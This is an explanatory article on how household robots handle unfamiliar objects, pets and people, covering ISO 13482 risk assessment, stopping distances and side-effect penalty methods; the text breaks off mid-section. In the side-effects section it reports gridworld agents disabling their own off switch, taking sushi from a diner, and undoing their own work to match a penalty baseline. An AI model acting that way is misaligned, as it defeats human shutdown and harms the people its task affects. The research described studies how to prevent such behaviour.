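# Household robots facing unfamiliar objects, pets and people: objectives, uncertainty and fallbacks

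## How a household robot can meet something it was not built for

A household robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves through a home, or moves things in it, without a person steering each motion. Nearly all household robots on sale do a single job. The International Federation of Robotics counted almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025 by a sample of 238 suppliers, a figure it does not scale up to the whole industry (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). In 2024, 97% of consumer robots sold were for domestic tasks, according to the federation's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025). The typical one is a robot vacuum, a low disc that can push, suck up or smear whatever it runs over and can do little else. Few owners would call self-cleaning litter boxes and automatic pet feeders robots, but they raise some of the same problems because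 their parts move close to an animal with nobody watching.

The federation counted far fewer service robots for workplaces, with almost 250,000 sold in 2025, mostly for carrying goods, guiding visitors and cleaning floors. It also counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids meant for commercial use. It noted that most humanoid applications remain specialised and often need teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance.

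The newest group is general-purpose home robots, which have arms and are intended for many chores. 1X takes pre-orders for NEO, a humanoid that costs early buyers $20,000, according to The Robot Report. These buyers can book a remote operator for any chore the robot has not learned. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gave the end of 2026 as the target for the first private deliveries. In *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, Shen and Du (2026) described a SeeLight S1 robot in Wuhan that heated chicken and served breakfast in a model apartment in under eight minutes after a spoken request. They wrote in June that the first 100 robots had entered household testing, but China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026), published a day later and apparently about the same trial, gave the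 third quarter as its start. Humanoid cleaning is also sold by the hour. Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home for €26 an hour?* (2026) reported a waiting list for one service, and Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reported on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids for cluttered, unpredictable homes.

When household robots meet something unfamiliar, one with hands that is asked to do anything a housekeeper might do can cause much more damage than a robot vacuum.

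### Objectives, constraints and policies

A robot's behavior in a home depends on its objective, which is what its makers built or trained it to achieve, including the penalties and limits they placed on how it does so. A vacuum's objective might be to cover as much floor as possible, with a small penalty for each minute and each bump. A constraint is a limit the robot must respect even when breaking it would help with the task. The no-go zones that 1X promises for NEO, parts of the home the robot will never enter, are constraints. A penalty for bumps is not a constraint, because cleaning enough extra floor can outweigh it.

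The policy is the rule or neural network that turns what the robot senses into actions. In new home robots it is often a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. When the robot should not continue its task, it needs a fallback, such as slowing, stopping, setting down a load or asking someone.

An object, animal or situation is unmodelled if it is missing from any of three places: the robot's list of objects, its training data or its designers' hazard analysis. It can be missing from one and present in another. For example, a robot's training images may include many cats even though its designers never considered how its arm could injure one.

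Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, give the usual anatomy of these models. A visual encoder turns camera images into numbers, a language model combines those numbers with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the motor commands. Formally the policy is a conditional probability,

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l),$$

the chance of choosing action $a_t$ at time $t$, given everything the robot has observed up to then ($o_{\le t}$) and the instruction $l$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. Engineers usually set them by imitation. They collect $N$ demonstrations, many of them recorded while people teleoperate robots. Demonstration number $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps and comes with its own instruction $l_i$. The engineers then adjust $\theta$ to minimise

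$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log \pi_\theta\big(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,\le t},\, l_i\big).$$

The formula trains the policy to make the demonstrators' actions as probable as possible. It has no term for harm. The policy may learn to steer around cats if the demonstrators did, but if no cat appeared in the recordings, the formula doesn't reward or penalize any way of treating one.

A robot trained this way may still cope with a cat. Most such models start from networks already trained on huge collections of web images and text, and Li and colleagues credit that earlier training for the models' ability to handle new objects and follow new instructions. But engineers have to measure what carries over and how far, and not all models start from the same training. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a report from Tencent's technology desk, says that Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids,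 built its Helix 02 model on an existing vision-language model, but started the newer Helix 2.5 from random numbers and pretrained it only on the company's own recordings of human behaviour. The two models could therefore have quite different gaps in what they can handle.

### One request, from instruction to result

Suppose a two-armed robot is carrying a mug of hot tea through a living room when its owner asks it to clear the room. Toys and clothes are scattered around. A hearing aid has fallen on the floor, a cat is asleep under a blanket, and a toddler is visiting.

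Companies are trying to sell something close to this. In remarks carried by eWeek's *Figure's Humanoid Robot Picks Up Toys, Wipes Surfaces in New Demo*, Figure put tidying the living room near the top of the jobs people would want done, and called it incredibly difficult because the room changes constantly. *π0.5* (2025), from another robotics company, Physical Intelligence, similarly explains that each home has different objects in different places, so a robot has to work out how to do even a simple task in a setting it has never encountered.

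In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) distinguish six things that must stay connected when a robot meets something unfamiliar: the task objective, the intended safety requirement, the form in which engineers implement that requirement, the evidence the robot has, the action it selects or permits, and the physical outcome. A gap can open between any two of them.

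The instruction "Clear the room" doesn't specify what to do with most things in the room, including the tea and the hearing aid. The owner could hardly have mentioned the hearing aid, since nobody has noticed it is missing. If the robot's objective is an empty floor, dropping the hearing aid into the toy basket counts as progress.

The designers may intend a safety requirement that the robot never spill a hot drink on a person or an animal, but the rule they implement could be to keep the mug a set distance from any detected person. That rule doesn't cover animals, so the robot can obey it and still spill tea on a cat.

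Perception is the obvious place to look for omissions, but how to find them depends on the robot's design. In a modular robot, one program labels objects, another records where they are, and a planner works from the record. An engineer can read the list of labels and see that "hearing aid" is missing. An end-to-end system may have no such list. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* states that the model folds towels "without explicit object-level representations", which the company considers too brittle for floppy things. That is a reasonable engineering choice for towels, but it means that anyone judging the robot has to check the training data for hearing aids or test the robot with one.

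Planning turns the request into steps, and motor control turns steps into movement. Figure's *Helix* describes a design that divides this work between a slower network, which handles high-level goals, and a fast one, which issues actions 200 times a second. According to *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure has since extended the fast network to control the whole body, from the legs to the individual fingers. The network takes input from head and palm cameras, touch sensors in the fingertips and the robot's sense of its own posture. It works on top of a lower-level controller that the company trained in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments.

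Each level can leave out something different. If a cat is asleep under a blanket, the planner may still choose "fold the blanket" because it considers only the blanket, and the fast network can then adjust the robot's grip to the cat's shape. Anyone assessing the lowest level would want to know whether any of those simulated bodies ever held an open mug. Many vision-language-action models also predict a series of future actions from one observation, as Li and colleagues explain. This makes movement smoother, but the robot plans afresh less often, so it may respond late if the cat wakes up.

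Mistakes also build on each other over a long task. If the robot mistakes the hearing aid for a toy part, it puts the aid in the basket and piles other toys on top, and the basket is in a cupboard by the time the owner starts searching. Tsai and colleagues conclude more generally that passing a safety check shows only that an action satisfied one representation, on one set of evidence, at one moment.

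### Four ways to be unprepared

The hearing aid is an object of unknown kind, which is the case most people think of first and the one on which companies have published the most encouraging numbers. Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes where it had collected no data. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model without the human-behaviour pretraining. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, gives the count as 237 successes in 420 trials. This is a large improvement, but 腾讯科技 explains that the model had already trained, in other places, on the three chores in the test (tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels). Staff set out toys, towels and bedding that were absent from the training data for those chores. Putting an unfamiliar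 toy in the basket is still right, but a robot that does the same with the hearing aid, which looks much like one more small plastic thing on the floor, has made a mistake.

Better object recognition may not help at all with the blanket. The robot has handled blankets and may well have cats in its training data, but the relation between them, with the blanket covering and hiding the cat, is new. Tsai and colleagues give a clearer example, in which someone asks a robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The robot can recognize both the lamp and the pitcher. Its arm can follow a path that touches nothing and still drag the pitcher to the floor. They suggest testing for this by changing only the route of the cord and keeping the lamp, the pitcher and the request the same. A robot that behaves the same way in both versions has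 not taken the cord into account. Their scenarios are thought experiments, so they show that a capable robot could fail this way but not how often one would.

People and animals can move after the robot has assessed the room. The robot may correctly locate the toddler and judge the path clear, but a second later the toddler may be hanging on to its arm or reaching for the mug. If the blanket moves, the cat might stay put or run out between the robot's feet. The robot could therefore label every object correctly and still act on outdated information about the room. Toddlers are also worse than adults at keeping out of the way of a moving machine.

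The unfamiliar thing can be a change in the robot itself, such as the liquid it is carrying, even when everything in the room is familiar. Tsai and colleagues compare two runs of one delivery in which somebody walks in front of the robot. The robot carries an empty container in one run and a container full of water in the other. Its usual stop works with the empty container but throws water at the person when the container is full. A gentler stop could avoid both the collision and the splash, but only if it begins earlier. The robot's tools can change too. In another of their examples, the robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted before it finishes rinsing the cloth. The task record still reads "cleaned" when the robot is next asked to wipe a pale chair.

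In practice, these cases can happen together. For example, a blanket moves, a cat bolts, and a robot carrying tea brakes hard to avoid the cat, spilling the tea on a toddler. The robot could cause this accident even if each of its responses had passed its own test.

### What a good outcome looks like

In the living room, the robot should put the mug of tea down somewhere stable and out of the toddler's reach before it does anything about the toys. Tsai and colleagues also say that a robot holding a drink should secure it before starting a new task. The robot can then pick up what it can handle safely, well away from the child. It should leave the blanket where it is unless it can establish what is underneath, and it should either leave the hearing aid or ask the owner about it. If the toddler keeps wandering into its path, it should stop and leave the tidying unfinished.

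The owner then comes back to an untidy room, a sleeping cat and an intact hearing aid. The robot has failed at its task, but Tsai and colleagues call this "safe noncompletion" and count it as a success for safety. They define safety as avoiding physical harm to people, animals, property and the robot itself, a scope they describe as consistent with ISO 13482, the international standard for personal-care robots. Figure's scoring would count the same outcome as a failure. According to 腾讯科技, a trial earned no partial credit, and one safety intervention by a human was enough to fail it. Those rules are strict and sensible for measuring capability, but they give the same score to a robot that stops harmlessly with two toys left on the floor and one that a person had to pull away from something. Readers cannot tell from the success rate alone how the other 183 trials ended, which matters more for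 judging whether the robot is safe in a home.

A household robot should do as much of a chore as it can without causing harm, then stop in a way that leaves no danger behind. Stopping early is not enough, because a robot that freezes while holding a mug over a toddler has abandoned the task and left the danger in place. Nobody would keep a robot that refused to enter any room with a child or a pet in it, however harmless that made it.

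Even this will not always be possible. Tsai and colleagues assume that the robot still has enough information, time and control to take a safe action, and that a fault elsewhere in the system cannot bypass its safety mechanism. Once the toddler has grabbed the mug and is pulling, the robot may no longer be able to prevent harm entirely. It can still try to limit the harm by tipping the tea away from the child, if the arm can manage it, and getting an adult.

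## Deciding who and what must be protected

A robot might put down its tea to protect a child, leave the blanket alone to protect a cat, and ask about the hearing aid to protect someone's property. Its makers have to decide who and what it should protect before they can write an objective or a constraint. They normally do this in a risk assessment, a structured search for ways a machine could cause harm and for changes that would make the harm less likely or less severe.

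The main reference for household robots is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The first edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers robots that help people in daily life outside medicine, including the "mobile servant robot", which travels around and handles objects. ISO defines a "safety-related object" as a "human, domestic animal, or property to be protected from harm".

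A note to the definition gives the maker considerable freedom, because the kinds of animals and property to protect depend on the robot's intended use. Leaving pets out of the brochure shouldn't excuse the maker of a home robot from protecting them, since the standard also applies to conditions that a maker can reasonably foresee, such as a cat in the living room. It is less clear whether that includes unusual pets such as tarantulas.

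### A risk assessment for one living room

The assessment begins with the robot's intended use, such as tidying rooms and carrying things, including drinks. The maker then has to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a toddler hanging on the arm, or an owner telling the robot to move a sleeping cat off a chair or leaving a child alone with it for five minutes because the child seems comfortable around it. Paul Yu, a member of the ISO working group on service robots, writes in Intertek's *How Robotics Safety and Design Shape Human Trust* (2026) that a robot must be safe even when someone interacts with it "incorrectly", as toddlers usually will.

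Next come the hazards. ISO supplies a list of typical ones in the 2014 edition but warns designers not to treat it as complete. Clause 4.2 requires them to search for hazards afresh for each design, with particular attention to eight matters. Several of these could have been written for the living room:

- the uncertainty of the robot's autonomous decisions, and the hazards that wrong ones could create;
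- the differing knowledge, experience and physical condition of users and "other exposed persons", such as a visiting toddler;
- unexpected movement of people, domestic animals and other safety-related objects, for example jumping in front of the robot from the side or from a higher level, which is a fair description of a cat on a bookshelf;
- uncertainty about the safety-related objects that a mobile servant robot handles.

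This is the most useful passage in the standard for dealing with unmodelled things. A designer can comply with it without ever having thought of hearing aids, but must consider that the robot will sometimes pick up something valuable or fragile and misidentify it. However, the standard doesn't define how much "particular consideration" is enough, so two competent teams could study the same robot and produce quite different lists of hazards.

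The designer then estimates the risk of each hazard. For the cat under the blanket, the probability of injury on a given day is a product of three others:

$$P(\text{injury}) = P(\text{cat under blanket}) \times P(\text{robot misses it} \mid \text{cat}) \times P(\text{injury} \mid \text{missed}).$$

In an invented example, the robot folds the blanket every day, the cat is under it one day in 20, the robot misses the cat nine times in ten, and one missed cat in ten gets hurt. That gives 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0045 injuries a day, or between one and two a year in a single home. If the robot had a better way of checking blankets and missed only one cat in ten, the rate would fall to 0.0005 a day, or about one injury in five and a half years. A family might accept that risk, but if the maker sold 10,000 such robots to similar homes, they would injure an average of five cats a day.

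Severity is harder to put a number on, so engineers often rate it in steps. A later draft of the standard also has designers rate the possibility of avoidance, meaning the victim's chance of getting out of the way, which is poor for a toddler. An assessor's first notes on the room might look like this:

| What could happen | Severity | Chance | Can the victim avoid it? | First change to consider |
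|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot tea spills on the toddler | High, with lasting burns | Low per trip, but there are many trips | Hardly | Carry no hot drinks with a child in the room |
| The hand grips the cat through the blanket | High for the cat | Moderate | Sometimes, if it wakes | Leave any blanket the robot can't check |
| The toddler pulls on the arm and the robot topples | High | Low | Hardly | Lower the robot's centre of gravity |
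| The robot crushes the hearing aid | No direct injury, but the owner can't hear | Moderate | No | Leave small unknown items where they are |

The changes in the last column all alter what the robot is or does, and designers should consider such changes first. ISO distinguishes inherently safe design, protective measures and information for use, and designers work through them in that order. For the tea, safe design could mean not carrying it, or carrying it only in a closed cup. A protective measure would be a sensor that slows the robot as the toddler approaches. Information for use would be a page in the manual telling parents to keep children away. That warning protects the toddler and the cat only if an adult has read it, remembers it and is in the room.

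The risk that remains after all this is the residual risk. ISO requires the maker to evaluate it and prove that it has been reduced to an acceptable level, but what counts as acceptable depends on the application and the intended use. The 2014 edition sets no numerical limit on injuries to children or pets.

It couldn't easily have had one, because ISO noted that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for impacts existed at the time. The pain-tolerance research ISO cited concerned adults, and the introduction said that future editions might include more complete figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women. A maker that borrows numbers from elsewhere has to show that they are appropriate, and a force limit measured on adult volunteers is poor evidence of how much force would hurt a toddler's fingers or a cat's ribs.

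### The spaces around the robot

One protective measure in the 2014 edition is based on distance. ISO defines several spaces around a robot that can move and change shape with it.

The monitored space is the region in which the robot's sensors detect safety-related objects. It can extend well beyond the robot's reach and include sensors fixed in the room. In the safeguarded space, the robot responds to such an object, for example by changing its path, slowing down or limiting its force. If the object enters the protective stop space, the robot performs a protective stop, an interruption that brings its motion to an orderly end. A toddler crossing the living room would typically enter these spaces in that order, so the robot would detect the child, then slow down, then stop.

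How big does the protective stop space have to be? Simple mechanics gives an idea. Suppose the toddler runs straight at the robot at speed $v_c$ while the robot moves towards the toddler at speed $v_r$. The robot takes a time $t_r$ to react and then a time $t_b$ to brake evenly to a halt. To be standing still before they meet, it must begin reacting at a distance of at least

$$d = v_c\,(t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + \tfrac{1}{2} v_r t_b.$$

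With a toddler at 1.5 metres a second, a robot at 0.5, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and half a second of braking, $d$ is about 1.5 metres, which is practical in most rooms. But if the robot is carrying an open mug of tea and needs two seconds to stop gently, $d$ grows to 4.1 metres, the full length of many living rooms, and the robot would have to stop whenever the toddler was in sight. These speeds and times are made up, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The child's running accounts for most of $d$, so slowing the robot helps less than one might expect. What the robot is carrying can matter more than its speed, which is another reason for it to put the mug down first.

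These definitions can leave unfamiliar things unprotected. Each space depends on the robot detecting a *safety-related object*, so someone must have put the object on the list and the sensors must be able to detect it. The cat under the blanket is on the list, but the sensors can't detect it, so the robot can reach into what should be its protective stop space and take hold of the blanket without stopping. A visitor's ferret could be in plain view of the cameras and still be unprotected if the software slows down only for people, cats and dogs.

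### The second edition

ISO's *Robotics* (2024) is the draft of the standard's second edition, which national standards bodies voted on in autumn 2024. It widens the standard's scope from personal care robots to service robots in homes and workplaces, adds clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts, and drops the clauses on robots that carry people. The "possibility of avoidance" rating also comes from this draft. Together with severity and probability, it helps to determine how reliable a safety function has to be. A stop function that protects a toddler would therefore have to be more reliable than one that protects alert adults.

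The 2014 edition dealt mainly with hazards to people but included domestic animals and property "where appropriate". The draft's scope is "limited primarily to human safety" and no longer mentions animals or property.

It is unclear whether animals have also been removed from the definitions. "Primarily" doesn't mean "only", and a committee can shorten a scope statement while keeping pets in the list of hazards. But the old definition may not have survived, because the committee reworked several related terms. For instance, the 2014 term "safety-related obstacle" is now "hazardous obstacle" in the draft. Before claiming that a robot is safe around pets because it meets the new edition, a maker needs to check that the edition's definitions or requirements include animals.

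ISO had not published the second edition of ISO 13482 by June 2026. Its catalogue entry, *Robotics*, still listed the 2014 edition as current and showed the second as a final draft in the approval phase. Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, which advertises a webinar by the testing company, refers to the "updated EN ISO 13482:2026 standard", but the year in that label doesn't establish that ISO has published the edition since.

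Some critics think the revision falls short even for people. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee objects that it sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no enforcement mechanisms that could deal with the complexities of people and robots working together. This is partly unfair. The 2024 draft has clauses on verifying and validating most of its safety measures, and an annex with an example of how to evaluate braking distance. But a braking test with a dummy in a corridor is weak evidence that a robot will be safe around a toddler who has learned that it stops when she stands in front of it and now does this for fun. Enforcement is a job for governments, which can take a robot off the market, because a standards body has no power to do so.

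### Machines and victims between the standards

The ISO draft doesn't apply to robot toys, or to cleaning robots and lawn mowers that come under standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Robot vacuums are therefore mostly outside the best-known standard for robots in homes. They come under IEC 60335-2-2, which covers ordinary vacuum cleaners as well as automatic battery-operated cleaners for household use.

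That is sensible enough for a machine that only cleans floors, but a vacuum with an arm that picks up socks is harder to classify. The draft applies to a robot with several intended uses if any one of them falls within its scope, so picking up socks should bring the vacuum under ISO 13482. The same rule keeps a humanoid under the standard even if it also vacuums. But the rule again depends on what the maker declares the intended uses to be, and a maker could describe the arm as a way of clearing the floor for cleaning.

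The IEC is working on another standard for household appliances that have become partly autonomous. Its undated proposal, *Household and similar electrical appliances*, explains that makers are giving some autonomy to more and more products that people used to operate by hand. The proposal leaves cleaners to IEC 60335-2-2 and personal care robots to ISO 13482. DIN published what appears to be its successor, a draft of IEC 63682, as *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), with objections due by July 2026. The draft covers reasonably foreseeable hazards "encountered by all persons" indoors.

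A self-cleaning litter box turns its drum while nobody is at home, when the only creature likely to be inside is a cat. Under that wording, the draft covers a person who might trap a finger while emptying the box, but not the cat, the more obvious victim, because it isn't a person. ISO 13482 is not much help either, because the machine may not count as a robot that serves people. General rules on electrical safety still apply, and the maker may still design the box well, but the cat's safety depends more on what the maker chooses to do than the owner's safety does.

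Other documents with promising titles don't fill these gaps. IEC 62849 gives methods for testing the performance of household robots on wheels or tracks, up to 1.75 metres tall, but doesn't cover safety (NEK, 2026). An ISO committee draft on mobile robots excludes non-industrial environments and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. In April 2026, ISO also had a working draft of safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, but that is an early stage, and it can be years before makers have to take such a draft into account.

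At least in Europe, the law covers a wider range of who and what must be protected than the drafts do. The ISO draft has annexes that link it to the EU's Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC and to Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which, as adopted, replaces the directive in January 2027. Both laws are meant to protect people and, where appropriate, domestic animals and property, which is almost the same list that ISO used in 2014. They exclude many household appliances, including most robot vacuums, but the EU's rules on electrical products cover those appliances and also name domestic animals.

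Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU has cited one in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. If the final edition of ISO 13482 deals only with human safety, this presumption won't extend to pet safety, which makers will have to demonstrate some other way. Many makers probably won't realize they have to do this.

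The corresponding North American standard is UL 3300, which covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. Its scope is broader than ISO's in one respect, because it includes education and entertainment robots. Intertek treats UL 3300 and the European requirements as things makers selling on both continents must plan for. A certificate under one doesn't automatically satisfy the other, so a buyer comparing two "certified" robots should check which standard each certificate names and which of the robot's uses it covers.

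### Should a standard name pets?

There are reasonable arguments for a standard that concentrates on people. Injury data for humans are already thin, and data for pets would have to cover everything from a hamster to a Great Dane. A test house can't certify a robot against a limit that nobody has measured. Protecting toddlers also gives pets some protection, because both are low to the ground, move unpredictably and often lie on the floor. A robot that moves slowly and presses gently to avoid hurting a two-year-old will also be safer for a spaniel. Finally, a standard that gave pets and people equal priority could lead a robot to protect a cat at a child's expense.

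Safeguards designed for people don't fully protect pets. Software that detects people may ignore cats, and a robot hand gentle enough for a toddler's arm can still crush a kitten. Cats may also sleep in the laundry the robot is about to load, which toddlers don't usually do.

A designer also cannot protect people properly without considering animals, because pets cause accidents as well as suffer them. A cat that runs between the robot's feet may escape unhurt while the robot falls on the cat's owner. An assessor who considers only how people move will miss this hazard, even if the assessor is concerned only with human injuries.

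There is too little data to set numerical limits for each species, but that is no reason to leave animals out of hazard identification. The 2014 clause about people and animals jumping in front of the robot contains no numbers, but it makes a design team less likely to finish the assessment without discussing pets. Removing the clause would save very little work, and the teams that need the reminder would be the most likely to skip the discussion.

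A maker that names pets among the things a robot must protect can still rank people first, animals second and most property third, and have the robot use that order when it can't protect everything. Some property should rank higher, because losing a hearing aid or a set of house keys can harm a person more than breaking a vase worth ten times as much. The maker should also publish the list of what the robot protects. If the designers considered only cats and dogs, a family with a rabbit would want to know before the robot arrives.

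## Writing an objective that covers things nobody listed

Once a maker has decided to protect the toddler, the cat and the hearing aid, its engineers have to put that decision into the robot's objective. They usually write the objective as a reward, a number the robot tries to make as large as possible, or as a cost, which it tries to keep small. A cost for crossing the living room might be

$$C = \text{metres travelled} + 20 \times \text{people bumped} + 5 \times \text{vases broken}.$$

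Suppose the shortest route is 4 metres long and runs over the hearing aid, while the route around it is 4.5 metres. The robot's formula counts only distance, so it drives over the hearing aid. Leaving the hearing aid out of the formula has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, so the robot would crush it to save even a centimetre, although no engineer ever judged it to be worth so little.

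*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) describes robots trained on a reward as "indifferent to anything left out inadvertently". It connects this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence. Anyone who describes an action has to specify what stays the same as well as what changes, and nobody could list everything that should stay the same in a living room.

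Many household tasks have shortcuts like the one over the hearing aid. *OopsieVerse* (2026) has 32 simulated household task instances, including opening drawers, shelving fragile objects and pouring water near electronics. Most of the tasks can be done with either an easy strategy that risks damage or a safer one that takes more care.

A robot trained purely by imitation doesn't add up penalties as it works, but it has a similar gap because its training formula contains no term for harm. Some of the methods below change the reward, so they suit robots that plan or learn by trial and error rather than ones trained only by imitation. Others check each action just before the robot carries it out, and engineers can add those to almost any policy.

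### Penalising side effects

Engineers could penalise the robot for changing the world more than its task requires, without listing the things it might change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward at every step:

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the robot's action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state. The function $d$ measures how far apart the two states are, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The researchers want a robot that walks around a vase but will still break eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through it, while the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for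 breaking the eggs.

Their measure of distance, relative reachability, is the average loss in the robot's ability to reach other states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

$S$ is the set of all possible states, and $R(x;y)$ is how easily the robot can get from state $x$ to state $y$. In the simplest version, $R$ is 1 if the robot can certainly get there eventually and 0 if it never can. A tiny world with three places for the robot to stand and one vase, intact or broken, has six states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all six, since it could always break the vase later. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only three, so the penalty is 3/6, or 0.5. If the detour loses the robot one point, any $\beta$ above 2 makes the robot take it, even though nobody told the robot that vases matter.

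A cruder measure would depend only on whether the robot can still return to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues reject this because the robot then gets the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability does better because the penalty grows with each broken vase, but it grows by less each time. If the tiny world is extended to many vases, the penalty for breaking $k$ of them is $1 - 2^{-k}$. The second vase adds a quarter and the tenth adds about a thousandth, so a robot that has already broken nine has little reason to spare the next. The researchers suggest giving more weight to the states people value, perhaps learned from human feedback, but that brings back some of the listing the method was meant to avoid.

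The choice of baseline matters just as much. If the robot compares the world with how it was at the start, it will try to stop other people changing anything. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a gridworld, a simulated board on which the robot moves from square to square. A conveyor belt carried sushi towards a hungry diner, and robots with this baseline took the sushi off the belt so that the diner couldn't eat it. A household robot with the same baseline might take a biscuit away from a toddler who was about to eat it.

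Penalizing differences from what would have happened had the robot never acted can instead lead the robot to undo its own work. In another gridworld, the robot earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it could fall and break. Under several versions of the penalty, the robot collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because a broken vase matched what would have happened without the robot.

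The best results came from comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, then following both cases forward to catch delayed effects. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided both mistakes. But doing nothing isn't always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing, so the penalty for spilling coffee on the seats disappears. A household robot holding tea over a toddler would have the same problem if its gripper opened when it lost power.

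Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with achievable goals. They give the robot some auxiliary rewards, which stand for other jobs it might have had, and penalise any change in how well it could do them. The method is called attainable utility preservation, and its reward is

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

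$Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the robot could collect for job $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that job, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The idea is that a broken vase interferes with every job involving vases, and spilled paint with every job that needs a clean floor, so the auxiliary jobs needn't resemble what the owner wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that five were enough to prevent the side effect in a gridworld where the robot could permanently push a crate into a corner.

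Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. A robot that maximised only its task reward failed three of them by jamming the crate, bumping into a person and disabling its own off switch. A planning robot with the new penalty passed all five. An earlier version of relative reachability failed the off-switch test and the test with the vase on the belt. They attribute these failures to its baseline and its way of counting changes, and expect it to pass with theirs.

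The formula penalises improvements as well as losses because of the off switch. A robot that stays on can achieve more than one that somebody has switched off, so disabling the switch counts as an improvement, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to it.

This protection makes useful work harder, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge. In these gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the run and with it every auxiliary job, so a goal worth 1 was in effect worth $1-\lambda$, and robots with a weight $\lambda$ above 1 never went to it. That is partly an artefact of how the runs ended, because a home robot can still do other jobs after it cleans the floor. But a large enough penalty makes a home robot sit still too.

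Shah and colleagues tested the objection with a toy train that stops unless someone gives it a fresh battery. Batteries are never replaced, so using one is irreversible. A robot rewarded only for reaching a door, with a relative-reachability penalty, let the train run down even though the owner wanted it running. Many of the tasks people want from a household robot, such as cooking an egg or throwing out a banana skin, are also irreversible.

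Some reversible changes do harm. If the robot drops the hearing aid into the toy basket, it can take it out again, so the simplest version of relative reachability gives no penalty, even though the owner can't hear and doesn't know where to look. These penalties don't require anyone to put a value on the hearing aid, but they can't account for its loss unless the robot's description of the world includes it.

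Computation has been the other obstacle. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which presents a test suite for side effects, similarly concluded that both penalties needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks, set in large random worlds where patterns grow and die by fixed rules. With a single random auxiliary reward, the agent finished its tasks and avoided many side effects.

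*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that adjusts $\lambda$ while the system runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. That would be useful in homes, since nobody knows the right $\lambda$ for a particular living room. But a low average accident rate doesn't rule out a severe accident, such as a scalded child, so a maker would still have to treat the worst outcomes separately.

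### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. The robot then meets lava, which she never considered. If it takes her reward literally, it drives in. But Alice tested her reward only where there was no lava, and a reward that heavily penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot therefore can't conclude that she doesn't mind about lava.

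The method turns this into a calculation. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice wrote, $\tilde M$ the environment she had in mind and $w^*$ the weights she really wanted. Then

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M)\,P(w^*),$$

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big).$$

$\xi$ is a route the robot would take in Alice's environment if it followed her written reward, and $\phi(\xi)$ counts what the route contains, such as squares of grass. The second line assumes that Alice tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. The number $\beta$ expresses how good she is at this. The result is a whole range of rewards she might have meant, and the robot plans for the worst of a sample $\{w_i\}$ from that range:

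$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w \in \{w_i\}}\ w^\top \phi(\xi).$$

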